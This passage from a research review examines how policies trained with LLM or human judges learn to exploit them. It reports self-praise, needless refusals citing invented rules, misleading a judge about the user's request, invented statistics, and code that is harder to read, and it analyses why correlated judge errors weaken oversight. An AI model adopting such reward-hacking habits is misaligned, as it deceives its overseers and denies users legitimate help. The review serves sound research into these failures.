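| Instructions | Wording | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | No exploitation | – | – |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
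| Health | Wording | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Format | No exploitation | – | – |

The last column gives scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on HealthBench. Policies that exploited a bias scored 6.0 to 9.6 points lower on IFBench and 3.0 to 11.3 points lower on HealthBench than those trained on the unbiased score. Before training, the policy had scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, so all three policies that exploited a bias on instructions, and the self-praising one on health, ended up worse than before reinforcement learning.

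The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps. If 20% of the successful outputs and 30% of the unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and the ratio would be about 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

Exploitation generally started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, the updates that reinforce those answers also make the feature more common. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the rubric score worked against it, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it.

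That explanation is plausible, but six runs are few, and the repeats with other bonus sizes fit it less well. Wang and colleagues reran the wording bias on health and the format bias on instructions with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, exploitation of the wording bias began earlier, although that bias had the lower odds ratio. With a bonus of 0.3, exploitation began at step 133 for wording (odds ratio 0.79) and step 316 for format (0.88). With a bonus of 1.0, it began at step 70 for wording (0.87) and step 262 for format (0.95). Wang and colleagues say the link between odds ratio and onset holds for every bonus size, but these figures contradict that.

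How easily the policy can produce a feature probably matters too. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the wording every time but the format in only 66% of attempts. Once exploitation had begun, the format also spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs at all three bonus sizes, whereas the wording went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but did little to speed up the spread of the format.

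The policy never exploited two of the biases, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the relevant features were too rare in its outputs. A policy seldom ends an instruction task with a blessing or answers a medical question in a rigid three-part format. This explanation matches the role of frequency in Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula. The policy might still have exploited these biases in a longer run.

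Some of the damage would have been easy to miss with a different test. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus lost 9.6 points on IFBench, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers, while the policy trained without any bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the habits their policies learned also raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

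## Does a stronger judge prevent exploitation?

A stronger judge usually delays or limits exploitation, but in most experiments so far it hasn't prevented it. Researchers disagree about which kind of strength matters.

On one account, how badly a policy can exploit a judge depends on the judge's own accuracy. A judge that reliably tells good outputs from bad ones has few errors to exploit, however capable the policy is. On the other account, it depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, and exploitation is worst when the policy is the more capable of the two. The first account implies that a developer can keep a good judge for several generations of policies, while the second implies that the judge becomes easier to exploit each time the policies improve.

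In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap account and report that exploitation came faster after they weakened their judge. But weakening a judge lowers its accuracy as well as its advantage over the policy, so this result fits both accounts.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang tried to distinguish between the two accounts by training policies of different strengths against judges of different strengths. The two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. The eight judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo model families. Their weights were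 frozen, and they gave verdicts without a reference answer or prior reasoning. Wang tested 12 pairings, with two to four runs each.

He measured each judge's accuracy before training by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a random correct answer from the starting policy a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The measure doesn't depend on where a developer sets the threshold for accepting an answer. Across the 12 pairings, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

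To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct answers. He then tracked f, the share of wrong answers above that threshold, and compared it with its starting value f₀:

fooled share = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

The result is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters first accepted 21.8% of the larger policy's wrong answers and later 54%, which gives (0.54 − 0.218)/(1 − 0.218) ≈ 0.41.

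The table shows the results for the smaller policy, with the judges ordered by AUC. The later figures for wrong answers and the fooled share are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled share | Held-out problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
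| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

More accurate judges were exploited less. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled share was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. But even the most accurate judge ended up accepting nearly half of the smaller policy's wrong answers, and the policy solved no more problems than before.

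No pairing produced a detectable improvement. The largest gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error on 200 problems. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more of the same held-out answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%.

To check whether the training recipe was too weak to teach either policy anything, Wang repeated it with gold labels as the reward. After 150 steps the larger policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so it failed to improve with the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the short recipe may explain why it didn't improve with the judges. The recipe doesn't explain the collapses in the table, since the smaller policy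 still solved 32% of the problems at step 150 when trained with gold labels.

Accuracy looked better on the training rollouts, where it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. During training, the policy picks each token partly at random, whereas the held-out test always took the most probable token. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's random samples were correct 23 percentage points more often, but its most probable answers had improved by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. This also happened early in training with gold labels, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but a developer who watched only the training rollouts could mistake it for better reasoning.

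The exploited errors were purely mathematical, unlike the brackets and stock openers of the previous section, so a filter for trick strings would miss them. The solution described earlier that adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 came from the larger policy while it trained with the most accurate judge, and every step before the last sum is correct. Wang and an LLM agent read 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted. The first error was a faulty plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The policies hadn't padded these answers either. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and the rejected ones 146.

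### Does the judge's accuracy or the capability gap matter more?

Wang expressed the capability gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40. The larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge has a gap of 1.49, because the judge is only slightly more accurate while the policy is much better. The first pairing's fooled share reached 0.3 by about step 17 and levelled off at 0.82, compared with step 45 and 0.41 for the second. If the gap determined exploitation, the first pairing should have resisted exploitation for at least as long as the second. Another comparison that Wang had also planned in advance gave a result in the same direction.

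These comparisons are evidence against the gap account, but 12 pairings are too few to be conclusive. The fooled share correlated less strongly with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), though the uncertainty is large enough that the true correlations could be equal. With only two policies, the gap is a rescaled AUC minus one of two constants, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon exploitation began.

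The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worries supporters of the gap account. Only one judge had fewer parameters than its policy, and the two were about equally capable. The judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy solved 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, with a share of 0.98, but the share was already 0.97 for the next larger judge with the same policy, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

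The two accounts may not be fully separable, because AUC depends on the policy as well as the judge. All four judges that were used with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, for instance, AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.697. A more capable policy probably makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so improving the policy would also make the judge less accurate.

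Gupta and Joshi report in their review that the share of wrong answers rejected by one reference-free verifier fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger, while the verifier stayed the same. The test used collected answers, so it doesn't show what a policy would have learned from the verifier.

Other studies suggest that a larger judge helps. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, the best validation reward was 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter verifier supplied the training reward and 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter one did. Haosen Wang cites work by Raychev and colleagues on creative writing, which used policies and judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. It found that the judge's size was the most important factor, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy. That paper did not pass peer review at the conference where it was submitted.

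However, size is a poor guide to how easily judges from different model families are fooled. Wang's three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. Greater accuracy doesn't always help either when developers have trained a judge for its task. Lyu and colleagues tested a trained verifier that was more accurate than the model it came from but led to exploitation more often. Wang limits his conclusion to judges that developers prompt but don't train for the task.

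Wang also looked for a better warning sign than AUC. The best of eight candidates correlated at 0.95 with exploitation over the first eight pairings, compared with 0.76 for AUC. He then fixed that candidate's predictions in advance and tested them on three new judges. The candidate put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while AUC got all three right. Random guessing would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test can't show that AUC is better, but it does show how easily a measure can look good on eight pairings.

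### Judges that reason before they score

All of these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that do reason first are harder to exploit on open-ended tasks. Such tasks have no answer key, so the researchers used scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as gold labels. They treated these scores as correct by definition, as Gao and colleagues had done with a reward model's scores.

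This gold judge gave outputs a score from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on more than 160,000 such scores to obtain two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

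1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

so a score that was three points off still earned 0.89. This last stage mainly taught them to finish their reasoning and give a valid score.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges on new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to 9, while the gold judge's scores rose for a time and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with the largest judge didn't help either, at any of the four strengths tried.

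With the reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the gold judge's scores rose together with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by these scores alone, reasoning appeared to prevent exploitation.

The researchers then read the outputs. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays and declared its refusal correct. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the output a 9. More than 100 outputs the researchers inspected by hand followed the same pattern of needless refusal, made-up rules and self-praise. The gold judge's instructions already said to give very low scores to outputs written to manipulate it. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge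 still missed it.

The policy in this example started as Llama 3.1, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, and trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues also tested it on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%. Of the 28 other models compared, only OpenAI's o3 did better, at 92.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On 500 harder prompts, mostly technical, the policy scored only 39.1%. GPT-4.1 and these competitors were among the leading models in 2025, though newer models have since replaced them. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did much worse on this benchmark.

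Training a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs gave an even more extreme result. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. It, too, praised its own answers, and it misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for.

So the gold judge was not a reliable measure of quality. A non-reasoning judge makes errors that the gold judge doesn't share, so a policy that exploits one gets a lower gold score. The reasoning judges had learned to judge so much like the gold judge that the policies apparently found errors common to both, and the gold score could not reveal that kind of exploitation. People found it only by reading the outputs, and they did not score the policies' answers systematically.

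Any benefit came more from imitating the gold judge's reasoning than from reasoning itself. Judges trained only by reinforcement learning, without first imitating the gold judge's reasoning, also reasoned before scoring, but policies still exploited them, and the policies' gold scores fell. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced exploitation compared with its non-reasoning counterpart but didn't prevent it. Using an unmodified Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as a reasoning judge improved the gold score only slightly.

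### Trading speed for robustness

Reasoning takes time, and Liu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a judge needs. They had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained one version of the 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate its output at each level. The table shows each version's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column is the average length of the reasoning multiplied by the 76,800 rollouts in the small training run described at the start.

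| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning per judgment | Agreement with the gold judge | Tokens for 76,800 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 3.3 million |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 15 million |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 75 million |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards soonest and exploited that judge most severely. The gold judge rated policies trained with the medium-effort judge higher, especially those trained from one of the three starting models, but on average it still rated them lower than policies trained with the high-effort judge.

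Raising the judge's effort trades speed for robustness. Going from low to medium effort takes nearly five times as many tokens and adds 6.1 points of agreement. Going from medium to high takes about five times as many again and adds 3.4 points. On the same hardware, the time per judgment grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. At high effort, the average judgment was about half as long as the 2,048-token limit on the policies' answers.

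The comparison is not perfectly even, because the low-effort judge was trained on about 125,000 examples and the other two on about 165,000. The larger problem is that the extra tokens made the judge a closer copy of a gold judge that the policies had learned to fool. High effort therefore protected only against errors that the gold judge did not make.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide

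Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. By that test, Liu and colleagues' reasoning and non-reasoning judges scored similarly. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had an agreement of 87.8 with the gold judge. With a rubric for each prompt, its agreement rose to 89.7, slightly above the 89.3 of the best reasoning judge. Yet the policies trained with the rubric-guided judge exploited it, and their scores from the gold judge fell, which did not happen to the policies trained with the reasoning judge.

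A fixed test can't capture this difference because training changes the outputs the judge assesses. Suppose judge A classifies 96% of ordinary outputs correctly but always accepts one kind of bad output, which makes up 1% of the test set. Its accuracy on the test is 0.99 × 96% ≈ 95%. Judge B classifies 90% of every kind of output correctly, so A looks better. If a policy then learns to produce the bad kind 80% of the time, A's accuracy drops to 0.2 × 96% ≈ 19%, while B's stays at 90%. Haosen Wang's frozen judges show the same change in practice. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later, although only the answers had changed.

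If changing outputs are the cause, a fixed test should be a better guide when the policy doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a set of test questions for reward models and compares 113 models' scores on it with their results in best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The test scores predicted these results well. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models, which a test of the reward model alone can't measure. *RewardBench 2* also cites earlier work showing that a reward model may rank answers correctly but score them so similarly that some training methods learn little from the scores.

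Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some are harmless. For example, GRPO is unaffected if a judge scores every answer two points too high. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested several kinds of faulty reward on tasks built from published access-control rules, for which a program can compute the true reward of every rollout. Errors that preserved the ranking of the rollouts, including those of an LLM judge, were harmless. A checker that was too lenient about a proxy for the real requirement did damage in every repeat run. So a judge that makes many errors can be safe to train on if it still ranks the rollouts correctly, at least until the policy finds outputs that the judge ranks wrongly.

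### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for a measure that developers could take before training and that would better predict how training turns out. They first compared Qwen3-14B, a general model, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging. Both judges choose the better of two answers, and their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three test sets of human preferences. Lai and colleagues then trained the same policy with each judge. Both rewards rose steadily, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

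The difference showed in the explanations. In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and gets two replies, one sympathetic and one clinical. A judge picks the sympathetic reply, as people would, but explains that its bulleted list makes it easier to read. This choice counts as correct in an accuracy test. In training, though, a judge that relies on bullet points will reward them in answers that have no other merit.

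Lai and colleagues measured this by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation gave the same main reason. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reason failed this check in 59.0%, 36.7% and 62.4% of cases on the three test sets, compared with 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then calculated a stricter accuracy, counting a choice as correct only if its reason also passed the check. This measure had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the resulting policies, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

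Those figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published results for the other six judges give correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still does better, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. The six judges were all versions of two Qwen models, so their results may not apply to other model families. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the stricter measure on two of the three test sets, which isn't surprising, since it had written the reference explanations.

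Lai and colleagues also trained some judges with a reward for correct choices alone and others with a reward that required a sound reason as well. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judges. The last column gives the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy with a sound reason | Average score of the resulting policy |
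|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained for judging | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Trained on choices | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |

Training the judge on choices alone made it 6.5 points more accurate but did not improve the policy. Training it on reasons as well produced the best policy. The same was true with 14-billion-parameter judges, where the policy averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for training on choices alone. Differences of two points could partly be chance. Most of the gains came from general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge scores the answers, while mathematics scores mostly fell. Given what Liu and colleagues found on Arena-Hard, higher scores there are weak evidence of better answers.

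The most direct way to evaluate a judge is to train a policy with it and measure how well the policy performs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. To validate the benchmark, it compares the models' scores with the performance of the policies they produce, in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and reports a much closer match than other benchmarks achieve.

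A trial run of this kind takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues' longest runs with reasoning judges used 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours per policy. A shorter trial may end too early, since their policies' gold scores began to climb quickly only after 700 steps or more. Evaluating the finished policy also requires a measure it hasn't learned to exploit, and in their case even a much larger judge didn't meet that requirement.

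## Does an exploit fool only the judge it was learned against?

Some exploits work only on the judge that supplied the reward, or on a few judges like it. Others work on most language models, and some also mislead people. A developer needs a different check to detect each kind.

### One judge, many models, or people too

A second judge can expose the lone bracket described earlier. With the prompt that Lyu and colleagues used, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted it as the answer to most maths problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. If a policy trained with the first model began to answer with brackets, its reward would rise and its score from the second model would collapse. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern with their non-reasoning judges. But the result depends on which second judge is used, because at least two others that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted the bracket on most problems and would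 also have given the policy high scores.

The opener "Thought process:" works on more models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which come from different developers, both often accepted it. Using one to check a policy trained with the other would reveal little. A person or a comparison with an answer key would expose the exploit immediately, because the response contains no answer. Similarly, people read the outputs and discovered the refusals with invented rules that also fooled GPT-4.1.

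People can also miss flaws. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a faulty program that passed every test a human evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The evaluators had ten minutes per program. Exposing this kind of error takes a more thorough check, such as the benchmark's full test set, which averages 34 tests per problem.

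### Errors that spread from one judge to others

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) tested whether wrong answers that a policy learns from one judge also fool others. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school-level maths problems and judge its own answers without a reference answer, then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

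Zhou then gave the wrong answers to four judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

The exploit transferred to all four judges, though only weakly to Llama. Zhou's figures imply that Llama's acceptance of all the answers, right and wrong, rose from about 54% to 58%, and Gemma's from 81% to 93%. Checking the policy with either as a second judge would therefore have shown an improvement that didn't exist.

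A repeat of the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge suggests that exploitation caused the transfer. The policy exploited its judge in three of five runs. Zhou checked two of those three with Qwen3 4B, whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 35% to over 60%. The rate did not rise in a run without exploitation.

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer can assess only how plausible an answer looks, and different models find similar answers plausible. The first policy's low accuracy also left unusually many wrong answers to exploit. When that policy could reason before answering, 84% of its answers were correct before training, and after training the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

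### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even so, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

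Models from the same company shared more errors in both sets. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but erred independently. If two models agree on 70% of questions and their expected agreement is 50%, κ is 0.4. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had a higher κ with models of similar ability from other developers. Replacing both the policy and its judge with stronger models may therefore leave them with more errors in common.

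### Judges that favour related models

Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. A judge that works out its own answer will accept a wrong one if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used each judge's answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

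Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

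Judges can also prefer their own outputs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

Only some judges show this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

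### Why three judges can be worth fewer than two

Suppose that each of three judges wrongly accepts 100 out of 1,000 bad outputs. If their errors are independent, the number that fools all three is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

Now suppose that 40 of the outputs fool all three judges because of a shared weakness, and that each judge's other 60 errors fall independently among the remaining 960. The number becomes

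40 + 960 × (60/960)³ ≈ 40.

Each judge is as accurate as before, but 40 times as many bad outputs get past all three. A policy that learned to write outputs like these would earn the full reward every time, and the judges' agreement would seem to confirm that the outputs were good.

The correlation between any two judges' errors in this example is 0.375, which is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k judges into a number of independent votes:

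effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This gives 2.2 for the nine judges and 1.7 for three judges with the same correlation. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel, of ten open-weight judges, was worth 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 votes. In that panel, though, the correlation was clearly higher within families (0.53) than between them (0.34), and the panel still beat every individual judge.

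Chenyu Zhou measured how often a panel of three judges accepted wrong answers before and after a policy learned to exploit one of them. Before training, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76 ≈ 24% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. After training, independent errors would have produced 47%, and the actual figure was 55%. The correlation between their errors mattered less by then because each judge had become easy to fool on its own.

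### People as judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes people worse at judging a policy. In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests.

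The question-answering policies were trained with two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming reward was a rule that imitated a hurried evaluator by running only the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
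|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The policies had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and to write programs that were harder to read. Policies rewarded for correctness misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were probably the cause.

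But the experiment may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the experiment's code cut the passages to about a tenth of their length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

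Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no exploitation. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The shortened passages therefore explain only part of the original result. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

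In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers shorten their training texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This reasonably models a rushed labeller, but their own evaluators had the passage. Their study shows that people can fall for exploits learned from a flawed reward, but it doesn't show how often normal training produces them.

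There is other evidence that human approval can be a poor guide. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's preference data, in which people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators.

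### Are LLM judges easier to exploit than people?

There are good reasons to expect an exploit to work less well on human labellers than on the frozen judge it was learned against. A frozen judge makes the same error at every step, so it rewards the exploit consistently. People vary more; in the programming study, the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was only 0.63. An exploit that works on only some labellers earns less on average, and in the planted-error experiments described earlier, the policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. Someone who sees the same odd phrase in 50 answers may also start to mark it down, whereas a frozen judge scores each answer separately.

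However, variation between people protects only against errors they don't share. If most labellers prefer flattery, averaging their labels preserves that preference. People also get tired and don't always notice a new trick. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes.

Kohli's study gives a rough comparison of shared errors among people and among LLM judges. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine LLM judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so an error that most people shared would have counted as correct. The comparison also used fixed examples, not outputs from a policy that was learning to fool its judges.

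In RLHF, the reward model that scores the rollouts repeats its errors as consistently as a frozen LLM judge does, so the advantages of human judges apply mainly when people keep supplying new labels during training.

No experiment seems to have trained one policy on people's live judgments and another on an LLM judge's, then checked both with the same gold labels. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since people would have to judge every rollout. Chandna and colleagues originally planned to use AI feedback instead of human feedback to study the effect that Wen and colleagues had reported, but they report no results for it.

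## Do rubrics make a judge harder to exploit?

A rubric can make some of a judge's errors less common, but it also gives the policy a list of things to include. The policy can get better at covering that list while its answers get worse overall. Most of the evidence for rubrics is benchmark gains. The most detailed study of exploitation found that a cheap judge gave many wrong verdicts. When the study used a much better judge, it found a fault in the rubrics themselves.

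### The case for narrow questions

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide what matters in an answer and how much. A rubric criterion such as "names two symptoms that need urgent care" leaves less to decide. Rubric rewards are also easier to correct than a single score, because someone who disagrees with a reward can see which criterion produced it and rewrite that criterion.

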